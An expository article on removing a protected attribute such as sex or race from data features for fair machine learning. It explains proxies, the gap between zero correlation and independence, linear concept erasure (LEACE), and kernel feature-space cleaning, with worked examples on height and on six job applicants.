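# Uncorrelated but not independent: how the choice of kernel decides what cleaned features still reveal about a protected attribute

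## What does it mean to remove a protected attribute from features?

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that should not influence a lender's, employer's or court's decisions about people. Features are recorded facts about those people, such as income, occupation, schooling and height, that a statistical model uses to make predictions about them. Removing a protected attribute from features means altering them so that they no longer reveal it, while otherwise changing them as little as possible. X stands for the original features, S for the protected attribute and Z for the altered, or cleaned, features.

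Part of the motive for removing a protected attribute is legal. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes two kinds of harm that US anti-discrimination law recognises in fields such as lending. Disparate treatment is using a protected attribute, or a proxy for it, to make a decision. Disparate impact is a gap in outcomes between groups that results from a seemingly neutral process. The traditional defence against disparate treatment is to keep S out of the model.

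### Why deleting the column is not enough

The simplest approach is to delete the column for S from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Liu, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes*, point out that other features may correlate with S, and a model can use these proxies instead. Their example is redlining, where refusing services to whole neighbourhoods can exclude people by race without any mention of race.

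Sharma lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations among the features that can act as proxies for a protected attribute. Some proxies are blatant. The Adult dataset, a widely used set of US census records, has a "Relationship" column whose possible values include "Husband" and "Wife". If the sex column is deleted, the model still receives the sex of everyone in those two categories. Other proxies are subtler. Lenders seldom have their applicants' race on file, so they commonly estimate it from surname and address when they check their models for discrimination. A model that receives surname and address can use them to estimate race too.

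*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a lending system whose training data do not include skin colour. The system learns that people from one postal code often defaulted on their loans, and it penalises later applicants from there. If most residents of that postal code belong to one ethnic group, the penalty falls on that group. The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst call cases like this "redundant encodings", because other data also encode membership of a protected class.

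One can measure how much information about a protected attribute remains after deletion. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from all the remaining features. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recovery gives 1. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in the Adult records, 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays, and 0.98 for race in a set of crime statistics. It was lower for race in Compas, a dataset on reoffending (0.69), and in Folktables, a newer census extract (0.68). For every dataset except the X-rays, the classifier was logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features. The two low figures therefore reflect what a linear method can find, and a more flexible method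 might find more.

A feature can be a proxy for S without a noticeable correlation with it. In one of Sharma's simulations, a feature had a correlation of about 0.02 with group membership. Yet in one band of the feature's values, which held a tenth of the records, about nine in ten people belonged to the group, compared with two in ten overall.

One could delete the proxies too. In an experiment, Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly dropped the feature most correlated with S and retrained the classifier until it did no better than chance. But proxies are often useful for legitimate reasons. Length of credit history, for example, is evidence of both a borrower's age and their reliability. In Californian census data from 2018, Sharma's test flagged education as a proxy for one racial category, because that group made up about 29% of people without a high-school diploma but only 12% of the whole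 sample. Removing the education column lowered the AUC of a model predicting income only from 0.896 to 0.887, but removing many proxies could lower it much more. Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017) had already noted in *Fair Kernel Learning* that discarding sensitive inputs may reduce accuracy and that correlated features enter the model anyway.

### Replacing X by something close to it

Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2020), in *Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels*, instead keep every feature but replace its values. They ask whether one can find a Z that stays close to X and is independent of S. Both conditions are needed because independence alone would allow Z to be a constant, which is useless, and closeness alone would allow Z to be X itself, which still reveals whatever it did before.

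The attraction of cleaning the features, as opposed to correcting one particular model, is that the guarantee carries over. If Z is independent of S, then so is anything computed from Z alone, whoever computes it and by whatever method. (Grünewälder and Khaleghi add a caution: no processing of a dataset after the fact can stand in for a well-designed experiment.)

The introductory example is height, with sex as the protected attribute. In *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults*, Fryar, Gu and colleagues (2025) report measurements of 2,690 men and 3,307 women in the United States between August 2021 and August 2023. The men averaged 175.1 cm and the women 161.2 cm, a gap of 13.9 cm, so height is a proxy for sex.

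We clean height by subtracting from each person's height the average for their sex. A man of 180.1 cm becomes +5.0 and a woman of 166.1 cm becomes +4.9, so they look nearly identical after cleaning. Each is taller than about three quarters of their own sex. To get numbers that still look like heights, we can add the overall average back to everybody. If the population is half men and half women, that average is 168.15 cm, and the net effect is to subtract 6.95 cm from every man's height and add 6.95 cm to every woman's.

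The quantity subtracted here is a *conditional mean*. In symbols, E[X] is the average of X over everyone, and E[X | S] is the average of X among people who share a given value of S. It takes the value 175.1 for a man and 161.2 for a woman. The cleaned height is then

Z = X − E[X | S] + E[X].

No other Z with equal averages for the two sexes is closer to X in mean squared distance. Suppose both groups have the same average m in Z. Then the men's heights must change by m − 175.1 on average and the women's by m − 161.2, and the mean squared change within each group is at least the square of its average change. The mean of these two squares is smallest when m is halfway between the original averages, at 168.15, where it equals 6.95², or about 48.3 square centimetres. Lowering every man's height and raising every woman's by exactly 6.95 cm achieves this minimum.

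In practice, an organisation can use this formula only if it holds S, the attribute it wants to remove, because subtracting the average for a person's sex requires knowing that person's sex. Sharma's own method for adjusting proxies uses the attribute only in training and uses the other features to make decisions.

### Covariance and independence

What has the subtraction achieved? The answer depends on which notion of "unrelated" one has in mind. *Covariance* measures whether two variables tend to rise and fall together:

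Cov(X, S) = E[(X − E[X])(S − E[S])].

Two variables are uncorrelated when their covariance is zero. The covariance of X and S is the average, over everyone, of X's deviation from its average multiplied by S's deviation from its average. If S is 1 for men and 0 for women, again with equal numbers of each, men lie 0.5 above the average of S and, on average, 6.95 cm above the average of X. Women lie equally far below on both. The covariance of height and sex is therefore 0.5 × 6.95, or about 3.5. After cleaning, both sexes have the same average height, so the covariance is zero. The cleaned height is also *mean-independent* of sex, which means that its average is the same at every value of S.

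*Independence* is a much stronger condition. X and S are independent if, for every set A of possible values of X and every set B of possible values of S,

P(X in A and S in B) = P(X in A) × P(S in B).

If X and S are independent, knowing one gives you no information about the other. A single pair of sets is enough to disprove independence. Let A be "taller than 175.2 cm" and B be "man". The median man in the survey measured 175.2 cm, so in the half-and-half population a quarter of all people are men above that line. Fewer than 5% of women exceed 172.5 cm, so at most 27.5% of the whole population is above the line. If height and sex were independent, half of the people above the line would be men, which is at most about 14% of the population. The actual figure is a quarter, so original height and sex are not independent.

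The case of cleaned height is less obvious. Independence implies zero covariance when the variances are finite, but Pérez-Rosero, Salazar-Dubois and colleagues (2025) note in *Notes on Kernel Methods* that zero covariance does not in general imply independence. Height is a mild example. The middle 90% of men in the survey span 25.0 cm, from 162.2 to 187.2, and the middle 90% of women span 22.9 cm. Subtracting a group's average shifts the whole group along the scale without changing its spread. A cleaned height very far above or below the centre is therefore still a little more likely to belong to a man.

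### Kernels and feature spaces

Would anybody's decision ever depend on spread? It would if the rule had two ends. Imagine a job open only to people between 160 and 190 cm tall. A linear rule in height multiplies the height by a number and compares the result with a threshold, so it has one cut-off point and cannot express a range. A rule that also uses the square of height can. The condition

−x² + 350x − 30,400 > 0

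holds exactly when x lies between 160 and 190. At 175 the left side is 225, and at 195 it is −175.

Kernels give a model a systematic way to use such curves. A *kernel* is a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their transformed versions. (The inner product of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of their matching entries.) The transformation is the *feature map*, written φ, and the space of transformed inputs is the *feature space*.

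For the linear kernel, k(x, y) = xy, nothing happens to the input: φ(x) = x. The quadratic kernel is k(x, y) = (1 + xy)². Multiplying it out gives

(1 + xy)² = 1 + 2xy + x²y²,

and this is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) for the feature map

φ(x) = (1, √2 x, x²).

The √2 comes from splitting the 2 in the middle term into equal factors, one for x and one for y. For x = 2 and y = 3, the kernel gives (1 + 6)² = 49. The feature vectors are (1, 2√2, 4) and (1, 3√2, 9), and their inner product is also 1 + 12 + 36 = 49. *Interpolation with the polynomial kernels* (2022) gives the same construction for any degree and any number of input features, with each power or product weighted by the square root of its coefficient.

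The feature vectors are short enough to write down when there is one input feature, but with 100 input features the quadratic kernel's vector has 5,151 entries, since it includes the product of every pair. Computing the kernel still takes only one inner product of the original inputs, one addition and one squaring. Many learning methods need only the inner products between data points, so they can use k and never compute φ. Pérez-Rosero and colleagues describe this technique, known as the kernel trick.

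The last term is *direction*. A direction h is an element of the feature space, and for the quadratic kernel that means a list of three numbers. Its inner product with φ(x) is a function of x:

⟨h, φ(x)⟩ = h₁ + √2 h₂x + h₃x².

So each direction h is also a function of the original input, and we can write h(x) for the inner product of h with the features of x. This is the reproducing property, which gives the feature space its full name, reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Under the linear kernel, a direction is a single number, and the only functions are multiples of x. Under the quadratic kernel, the direction (0, 0, 1) is the function x² and (0, 1/√2, 0) is x, and the functions include every straight line and every parabola.

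The height requirement for the imaginary job is one of these directions, roughly (−30,400, 247.5, −1), with a threshold of zero. The rule is linear in the feature space, although it is curved in height. A model that uses the quadratic kernel can learn such a rule through ordinary linear methods, so a cleaning procedure that removes only straight-line trends between X and S may leave in information that the model then uses. Liu and colleagues criticize fairness methods that constrain covariance for removing only linear correlations. Pérez-Suay and colleagues used kernels to handle nonlinear relations, adding a penalty on dependence between the model's predictions and S to its training objective. Grünewälder and Khaleghi clean the features themselves, subtracting the conditional mean from φ(X) in the feature space, whereas the height example subtracted it from X.

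## Why does zero correlation leave dependence behind?

Subtracting each sex's average from height makes it uncorrelated with sex, but men's cleaned heights are still a little more spread out than women's. Zero correlation with S is the weakest of three conditions that a cleaned feature Z might satisfy. Mean-independence is stronger, and independence is the strongest, because it requires the whole distribution of Z to be the same at every value of S.

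If the variances are finite, independence implies mean-independence, which in turn implies zero covariance. When Z is independent of S, it has the same distribution at every value of S, and therefore the same average. When Z has the same average at every value of S, its deviations from that average cancel at each value, so the covariance is zero. Neither converse holds in general.

### Attributes with many values and attributes with two

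Let S be age, rescaled to follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1), and let Z = S² − 1. Then

Cov(Z, S) = E[(S² − 1)S] = E[S³] − E[S] = 0,

because positive and negative values of S cancel. Yet S determines Z completely. The average of Z is −1 for people of average age and 3 for people two standard deviations from it, so Z is uncorrelated with age without being mean-independent of it. Someone who sees Z = 3 learns that S is either 2 or −2, with equal probability. They cannot tell the old from the young, but they can pick out the two extremes together.

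With a two-valued attribute this cannot happen. Let p be the share of people with S = 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of Z in the two groups. Expanding the covariance gives

Cov(Z, S) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

For uncleaned height, the covariance is 0.25 × 13.9, the 3.5 found earlier. Since p(1 − p) is positive whenever both groups exist, the covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal, so "uncorrelated" and "mean-independent" mean the same thing here.

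When an attribute has three or more categories, whether a feature has zero covariance with it can depend on how the categories are numbered, which is arbitrary. Suppose three equally large groups, numbered 1, 2 and 3, have average incomes of 50,000, 20,000 and 50,000. Income has zero covariance with the group number, although group 2 is much poorer. Giving each category its own variable, equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, solves this problem. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a feature has zero covariance with all of these variables if and only if its average is the same in every group.

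### Independence as zero covariance between functions

One can also define independence through covariance, by looking at functions of Z and S as well as at the variables themselves. Z and S are independent if and only if

Cov(f(Z), g(S)) = 0 for all bounded functions f and g.

Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005), in *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence*, take a version of this theorem from a probability textbook by Jacod and Protter, in which continuous functions are enough. The idea of the proof is short. Let f(Z) be 1 when Z lies in a set A and 0 otherwise, and let g(S) do the same for a set B. Their covariance is then

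P(Z in A and S in B) − P(Z in A) × P(S in B),

and independence means that this difference is zero for every A and B. Conversely, if Z and S are independent, the average of f(Z)g(S) is always the product of the two averages. The earlier comparison of "taller than 175.2 cm" with "man" used one such pair of functions, and their covariance was at least 0.11. Grünewälder and Khaleghi start from the same fact, and take f from a feature space large enough for its functions to approximate these 0-or-1 functions.

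An ordinary correlation tests a single pair of functions, f(z) = z and g(s) = s. Mean-independence amounts to testing f(z) = z against every g. When S is 0 or 1, every function of S can be written as a + bS, so testing other choices of g adds nothing. Any dependence that correlation misses for a two-valued attribute therefore appears only in nonlinear functions of the feature.

The largest correlation that any f and g can produce is the *maximal correlation*, which Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi developed between 1935 and 1959. It is zero only under independence. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) presents zero maximal correlation as the full test and zero covariance as its weaker, "second-order" version. Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019) used maximal correlation as a training penalty in *Rényi Fair Inference*, arguing that fairness methods that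 constrain only the ordinary correlation can leave strong dependence in place. For Z = S² − 1, the ordinary correlation is 0 but the maximal correlation is 1, because g(s) = s² − 1 reproduces Z exactly.

Testing every function on a finite sample always finds a correlation, even between independent variables. Take 100 people with 100 different heights, and let f be 1 at each height that belongs to a man and 0 elsewhere. In that sample f has a correlation of 1 with sex, even if height and sex are independent in the population. Gretton and colleagues therefore restrict f and g to functions from a kernel's feature space, which makes the choice of kernel matter. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence, is zero only under independence if both kernels are of a kind called characteristic. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent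 data* (Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga, 2026) shows that with a linear kernel for one variable, HSIC tests only whether that variable is mean-independent of the other.

### Equal averages, unequal spreads

Suppose that two groups are equally common and that Z is normal with mean 0 in both, with standard deviation 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. Z is then mean-independent of S. How well can one guess a person's group from Z?

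The best guess at each value z is the group with the higher density there. Leaving out a factor that both share, the densities are e^(−z²/2) for group 0 and ½e^(−z²/8) for group 1. They are equal when

z² = (8/3) ln 2 ≈ 1.85, or |z| ≈ 1.36.

So the best rule is to guess group 1 when |Z| exceeds 1.36 and group 0 otherwise. It is right for about 83% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, or 66% of people overall, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

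The average hides a lot of variation between people. Near Z = 0, the odds favour group 0 by only two to one. But nearly 7% of the population has a Z above 3 or below −3, and about 98% of those people belong to group 1, so cleaning has hidden almost nothing about their group. A single nonlinear function is enough to show the dependence. Although Z has zero correlation with S, Z² has a correlation of about 0.34 with it.

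Real differences in spread may be much smaller. Men's heights, for example, are about 9% more spread out than women's. By the same calculation, if both distributions were exactly normal, the best guess of a person's sex from cleaned height would be right about 52% of the time.

### Two features that reveal S only together

Checking features one at a time can miss dependence altogether. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let S be the sign of their product, so S is +1 when Z₁ and Z₂ have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ. For example, Z₁ and Z₂ could represent income and distance from the city centre, each measured from its average, in a town where the richer members of one group live further out and the richer members of the other live closer in.

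If Z₁ is 1.7, then S is the sign of Z₂, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. S is also equally likely to be positive or negative given any other value of Z₁, or any value of Z₂. Each feature alone is therefore independent of S, and no function of one feature helps to guess the group, even though the two features together determine it.

The product Z₁Z₂ reveals the dependence. Its average is 2/π, or about 0.64, in one group and −0.64 in the other, and its correlation with S is also about 0.64. Ceccon and colleagues deleted the feature most correlated with the attribute until logistic regression did no better than chance. With enough data of this kind, logistic regression would do no better than chance from the start, so their procedure would delete nothing.

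### Uncorrelated normal variables

Uncorrelated normal variables Z and S are independent only if they are *jointly* normal, which means that every weighted sum aZ + bS is normal as well.

Two variables can each be normal and uncorrelated but still dependent. Let the protected attribute S be standard normal, and let a fair coin toss decide whether Z = S or Z = −S. Z is also standard normal, because the normal distribution is symmetric about zero. Given any value of S, Z is equally likely to be S or −S, so its conditional mean is zero. Z is therefore mean-independent of S, and their covariance is zero. But |Z| = |S|, so Z determines S up to its sign.

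The sum Z + S equals 2S after heads and 0 after tails, so it is 0 half the time. A normal variable with nonzero variance has zero probability of taking any given value. The sum is therefore not normal, so Z and S are not jointly normal.

Joint normality rules such cases out because of the form of the density. For two jointly normal variables with average 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, the density is proportional to

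exp(−(z² − 2ρzs + s²) / (2(1 − ρ²))).

Only the term 2ρzs involves both variables. When ρ = 0, this term vanishes, so the density splits into a function of z times a function of s, and the variables are independent.

This exception helps little with attributes such as sex or race, because a variable that takes only a few values is not normally distributed. The nearest equivalent is a feature that is normally distributed within every group, with the same spread in each. If the groups also have equal averages, their distributions are identical. With several features, the correlations between them must also match across groups.

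Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) note in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that removing linear traces of an attribute in a kernel's feature space would guarantee independence only if the transformed features were approximately normal. The quadratic kernel's features are not, since one of them is x², which is never negative.

### What equal averages do guarantee

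Equal averages are still worth something, and Belrose and colleagues state exactly what. They consider *linear predictors*, which multiply each feature by a weight and add a constant. A *loss* is a penalty for the mismatch between a prediction and the true value of S. It is *convex* if the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is the logistic loss used in logistic regression. Their theorem is that the following two statements are equivalent:

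1. Every group has the same average feature vector.
2. Under every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which ignores the features.

When the second statement holds, the features *linearly guard* the attribute. (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, had introduced guardedness as the inability of a given family of classifiers to predict the attribute.)

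The first statement implies the second by a short convexity argument. For any linear predictor, each group's average loss is at least the loss at the group's average prediction, because the loss is convex. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is the prediction at the group's average feature vector. If all groups share the same average vector, they also share the same average prediction. Predicting that constant for everyone does at least as well as the linear predictor, so the linear predictor can't beat the best constant.

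For the converse it is enough to find one convex loss that a linear predictor can lower when the averages differ. Take the logistic loss, a two-valued S and a single feature Z. Start from the best constant predictor, which gives everyone the probability p of belonging to group 1, and put a small weight on Z. The rate at which the expected loss changes is

E[(p − S)Z] = −Cov(Z, S).

If the covariance is not zero, a small weight with the same sign lowers the loss. No weight lowers it when the covariance is zero. Belrose and colleagues extend the argument to any number of features and categories.

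They also give a method for making the averages equal, called least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). It rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance, removes the part that correlates with S, and undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits (allowing an added constant) that equalise the averages, LEACE moves the features least in mean squared distance.

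Unlike subtracting a group average, applying a fitted LEACE edit to a new person does not require knowing that person's S. The drawback is clearest with a single feature, where a linear edit that cannot depend on sex can equalise men's and women's average heights only by giving everybody the same height. With more features, the edit can preserve much more. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, X₁ and S are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and X₂ = X₁ + S. Setting X₂ to zero would remove S with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces X₂ with X₁, as subtracting the conditional mean would do here, with a mean squared change of 1.

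### Accuracy is not a convex loss

The guarantee covers only linear predictors under convex losses, and both restrictions matter. The two groups from earlier, with equal averages but standard deviations of 1 and 2, satisfy the theorem, so no linear predictor lowers the expected squared error or logistic loss. But a linear rule with a single threshold, which guesses group 1 when Z is greater than 1.36 and group 0 otherwise, is right for 91% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, or about 58% of people overall.

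Accuracy is not a convex loss, so there is no contradiction. A wrong guess counts as one mistake however far the score is from the threshold. A linear score that is high for large positive Z must be low for large negative Z, where group 1 also predominates. Under squared error or logistic loss, the penalty for group 1 members with large negative Z grows with their distance from the centre and cancels the gain from those with large positive Z.

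The one-sided rule can do far better than 58% when the distributions are lopsided. Suppose everyone in group 0 has Z = 0, while in group 1, 90% of people have Z = −1 and 10% have Z = 9. Z averages zero in both groups, so logistic regression fitted to the whole population gives it no weight. But if the groups are the same size, guessing group 1 whenever Z is below −0.5 is right 95% of the time.

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier can be perfectly accurate while its logistic loss is close to that of a coin toss. If it always gives the correct group a probability of 51%, its loss is 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss. A guarantee that the loss can fall only slightly therefore puts no useful limit on accuracy.

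They propose a separate definition, under which no classifier in the family beats the best constant guess by more than ε in accuracy. They prove that when this holds for two equally large groups and linear yes-or-no classifiers, the gap between the groups' decision rates, summed over "yes" and "no", is at most 4ε. The two-spread example reaches this limit. The best linear rule is 8.07 percentage points more accurate than chance, and it assigns "yes" to 8.7% of group 0 and 24.8% of group 1. This gap of 16.1 points counts once for "yes" and once for "no", for a total of 32.3, or four times 8.07. So groups with equal average scores can still have different selection rates.

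Auditors often train a *probe*, a classifier meant to recover the protected attribute from the cleaned features. He, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that logistic regression fitted to the same data as LEACE must give everyone the same score, and so has an AUC of exactly 0.5. This result is guaranteed in advance and is no evidence about new data, where the averages may differ slightly. It also doesn't mean that every linear score ranks people at random. In the lopsided example, a member of group 1 has a lower Z than a member of group 0 in nine out of ten pairs.

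Combining several linear scores can break the guarantee too. Ravfogel and colleagues show this with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant, and the construction also works for the pair Z₁ and Z₂. Compute the four scores

Z₁ + Z₂, −Z₁ + Z₂, −Z₁ − Z₂ and Z₁ − Z₂,

and choose the largest. For the point (0.5, −2) they are −1.5, −2.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the fourth wins, and its signs match the point's: Z₁ positive, Z₂ negative. The winning score always identifies the quadrant, and the quadrant determines S. Each score is linear and has the same average in both groups, but choosing the largest is a nonlinear step. It is also an ordinary one, since any classifier that sorts people into more than two categories does it. In an experiment on short biographies, from whose numerical representations they had linearly erased gender, classifiers with four to eight categories recovered almost all the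 information about gender when trained for that purpose.

The guarantee also applies only to the population as a whole. Among people with positive Z₁, the sign of Z₂ is the attribute, so a one-sided rule in Z₂ always predicts it correctly. For this reason, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) supplements the usual linear probe with a nonlinear probe and with separate linear probes within each class of the prediction task. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), who introduce a nonlinear method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, likewise say that linear methods guarantee protection only against linear probes.

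The theorem applies to any list of features, including one that contains squares and products. In the two-spread example, the groups no longer have equal feature averages once Z² is added to the list, because Z² averages 1 in group 0 and 4 in group 1. A linear predictor that uses Z² lowers the expected squared error from 0.25 to about 0.22. Preventing this improvement requires equalising the averages of the transformed features φ(X), not only those of X.

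## How are features cleaned in a kernel's feature space?

Grünewälder and Khaleghi's method makes the average of φ(X) the same at every value of S. They derive the method by relaxing a stricter problem, which is to find the Z closest to X in mean squared distance among all Z that are fully independent of S.

### The closest independent features

In principle, the ambitious problem has a solution, which Xu and Strohmer (2022) describe in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* as a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of the groups' distributions. They look for the best S-independent prediction of an outcome, and X can take the place of the outcome. With a single feature, the solution ranks people within their own group, then replaces each person's value with the average of the values at that rank in every group, weighted by group size. *Fair Regression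 with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) also links the best independent prediction to a barycenter, for one-dimensional predictions and finitely many groups.

Xu and Strohmer give an example with two people in each group. Group A has the values 1 and 4, and group B has 2 and 3. Both groups average 2.5, so subtracting the group averages and adding back the overall average changes nothing, and each value still reveals its owner's group. Matching people by rank within their groups pairs 1 with 2 and 4 with 3. Replacing each value with its pair's average gives 1.5 for both low-ranked people and 3.5 for both high-ranked people. This makes the values independent of the group and moves each by only 0.5. Pairing 1 with 3 and 4 with 2 would also make them independent, but would move each value by 1.

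With several features there is no single ranking, since one person may be taller and another richer. Xu and Strohmer point out that earlier methods invert each group's cumulative distribution function (which turns a value into a rank), a step that does not carry over to many dimensions. Their method allows only affine maps, which multiply the features by a matrix and add a constant. It is exact when the features are jointly normal within every group, and approximate otherwise.

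Grünewälder and Khaleghi describe the difficulty in terms of kernels. When h ranges over the directions of a rich enough feature space, the earlier condition for independence, zero covariance between every h(Z) and every bounded g(S), becomes

E[⟨h, φ(Z)⟩ g(S)] = E⟨h, φ(Z)⟩ × E[g(S)].

The condition is linear in φ(Z), which would usually make it easy to handle, but φ(Z) must also be the feature vector of an actual input. Under the quadratic kernel, the vectors (1, √2 x, x²) form a parabola in three-dimensional space, and the midpoint of two points on a parabola is not on it. For example, the midpoint of φ(0) = (1, 0, 0) and φ(2) = (1, 2√2, 4) is (1, √2, 2). Its second entry requires x = 1 and its third requires x² = 2, so no input produces it. An optimiser therefore has to search along a curve, or a curved surface if there are more features, and the problem can become arbitrarily complex.

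### Letting Z leave the curve

Grünewälder and Khaleghi drop the requirement that some input produce the vector, so it can be any element of the feature space. For the quadratic kernel and one feature, this means any three numbers. From here on, Z stands for such a vector, and ⟨h, Z⟩ is its value in direction h.

They call Z and S *H-independent*, where H is the feature space, if for every direction h and every bounded function g

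E[⟨h, Z⟩ g(S)] = E⟨h, Z⟩ × E[g(S)].

This is *feature-space independence*. Because g can be any bounded function, it makes every ⟨h, Z⟩ mean-independent of S. For a two-valued attribute, the definition reduces to the vector equation E[Z | S = 1] = E[Z | S = 0].

The relaxed problem is to find the feature-space-independent Z that minimises E‖Z − φ(X)‖², where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The mean squared length of the feature vectors, E[k(X, X)], must be finite. Every bounded kernel meets this condition, and so does the quadratic kernel if X⁴ has a finite average.

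### The cleaning formula

The solution is the height formula from earlier with φ(X) in place of X:

Z = φ(X) − E[φ(X) | S] + E[φ(X)].

When φ(X) is a finite list of numbers, E[φ(X) | S] is the list of their averages among people who share a value of S. Some kernels have infinitely long feature vectors. The conditional mean still exists, and its inner product with any direction h is the ordinary conditional mean of h(X):

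⟨h, E[φ(X) | S]⟩ = E[h(X) | S].

The same holds for the overall average E[φ(X)]. Taking the inner product of h with each term of the cleaning formula therefore gives

⟨h, Z⟩ = h(X) − E[h(X) | S] + E[h(X)].

So one subtraction in the feature space cleans every function in it at once, without our having to list them. Under the quadratic kernel, the direction for x gives the cleaned height from the earlier example, and the direction for x² gives X² − E[X² | S] + E[X²].

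It is now easy to check that Z meets the constraint. Average ⟨h, Z⟩ over people who share a value of S:

E[⟨h, Z⟩ | S] = E[h(X) | S] − E[h(X) | S] + E[h(X)] = E[h(X)].

The right-hand side does not depend on S. Multiplying both ends by g(S) and averaging over everyone gives the definition of feature-space independence.

The formula also implies that, for a fixed h, cleaning shifts the scores of everyone with the same S by the same amount, because the difference between h(X) and ⟨h, Z⟩ is E[h(X) | S] − E[h(X)], which depends only on S. Cleaning therefore preserves the order of scores within each group, as well as the spread and shape of their distribution. Grünewälder and Khaleghi bound the size of the shift by ‖h‖ × ‖E[φ(X) | S] − E[φ(X)]‖, the norm of h times the distance between the group's average feature vector and the overall average.

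### Why no other choice is closer

The proof that this Z is optimal uses orthogonal projection. We treat each random vector as a single point, with E⟨U, V⟩ as the inner product of two points and E‖U − V‖² as their squared distance. The feature-space-independent vectors form a flat subspace, because adding or scaling them gives vectors that still satisfy the constraint. The point in this subspace closest to φ(X) is found by dropping a perpendicular from φ(X), so we need to show that φ(X) − Z is perpendicular to every vector in the subspace.

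Call this difference D:

D = φ(X) − Z = E[φ(X) | S] − E[φ(X)].

D depends only on S, and its average is zero. Let V be any feature-space-independent vector. Given S, D is fixed, while the average of V is E[V] whatever the value of S. Hence

E⟨D, V⟩ = E⟨D, E[V | S]⟩ = ⟨E[D], E[V]⟩ = 0.

Now let Z′ be a competing solution and set V = Z − Z′. Since D and V are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives

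E‖φ(X) − Z′‖² = E‖φ(X) − Z‖² + E‖Z − Z′‖².

The last term is positive unless Z′ equals Z with probability 1, so every other candidate is further from φ(X) than Z is. This is Grünewälder and Khaleghi's Proposition 4.

The minimum itself is the average of ‖E[φ(X) | S] − E[φ(X)]‖². For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, it equals p(1 − p) times the squared distance between their average feature vectors. (That distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a standard way to compare two distributions with a kernel.)

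The same argument applies to each direction h separately, so ⟨h, Z⟩ is the closest variable to h(X) that is mean-independent of S. The solution therefore does not depend on how the feature map scales its entries, for example by √2 in the quadratic kernel's second entry.

*LEACE* gives a similar result for the original features. When S is available for every person, subtracting the linear regression of X on S and adding back the average of X gives the features closest to X that have zero covariance with S. This method is called Oracle LEACE. If S is coded as one 0-or-1 variable per category, the regression predicts each group's average, so Oracle LEACE is the same as the cleaning formula under the linear kernel. The two can differ when S is a number. For the earlier feature S² − 1, with S standard normal, the regression has zero slope, so Oracle LEACE leaves the feature unchanged, while subtracting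 the conditional mean turns it into a constant.

### An example with six applicants

Suppose six people apply for a job, three from each of two groups, and X is their years of experience. X is 0, 3 and 6 in group 0, and 0, 6 and 9 in group 1. We treat these six people as the whole population and use the quadratic kernel. The first entry of every feature vector is 1, so cleaning does not change it. For readability, the table shows x without its factor of √2.

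| Group | x | x² | Cleaned x | Cleaned x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 21 |
| 0 | 6 | 36 | 7 | 48 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −12 |
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 5 | 24 |
| 1 | 9 | 81 | 8 | 69 |

Group 0 averages 3 for x and 15 for x², and group 1 averages 5 and 39. The overall averages are 4 and 27, so cleaning adds 1 to x and 12 to x² in group 0 and subtracts the same amounts in group 1. Afterwards both groups average 4 and 27.

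None of the six cleaned vectors is the feature vector of a possible applicant. The clearest case is the person in group 1 with no experience, whose "square" is now −12, although a square can't be negative. The relaxation allows such vectors, and how far Z lies from the curve will matter later for whether the whole vector reveals S.

Suppose the employer prefers a moderate amount of experience and scores applicants by h(x) = 9x − x². The original scores are 0, 18 and 18 in group 0, which average 12, and 0, 18 and 0 in group 1, which average 6. The cleaned scores are −3, 15 and 15 in group 0 and 3, 21 and 3 in group 1. Both groups now average 9, although the score is a curved function of experience.

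### What the guarantee covers

Every ⟨h, Z⟩ is mean-independent of S, no matter how nonlinear h is as a function of X. Since all groups have the same average Z, Z linearly guards S by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues.

The guarantee does not cover rules that are nonlinear in Z. If the employer interviews everyone with a cleaned score above 10, two of the three applicants in group 0 get an interview, compared with one of the three in group 1. The same threshold on the original scores would have selected the same three people. Squaring is also nonlinear. The cleaned values of x² have the same average in both groups, but the squares of the cleaned values of x average 22 in group 0 and 30 in group 1.

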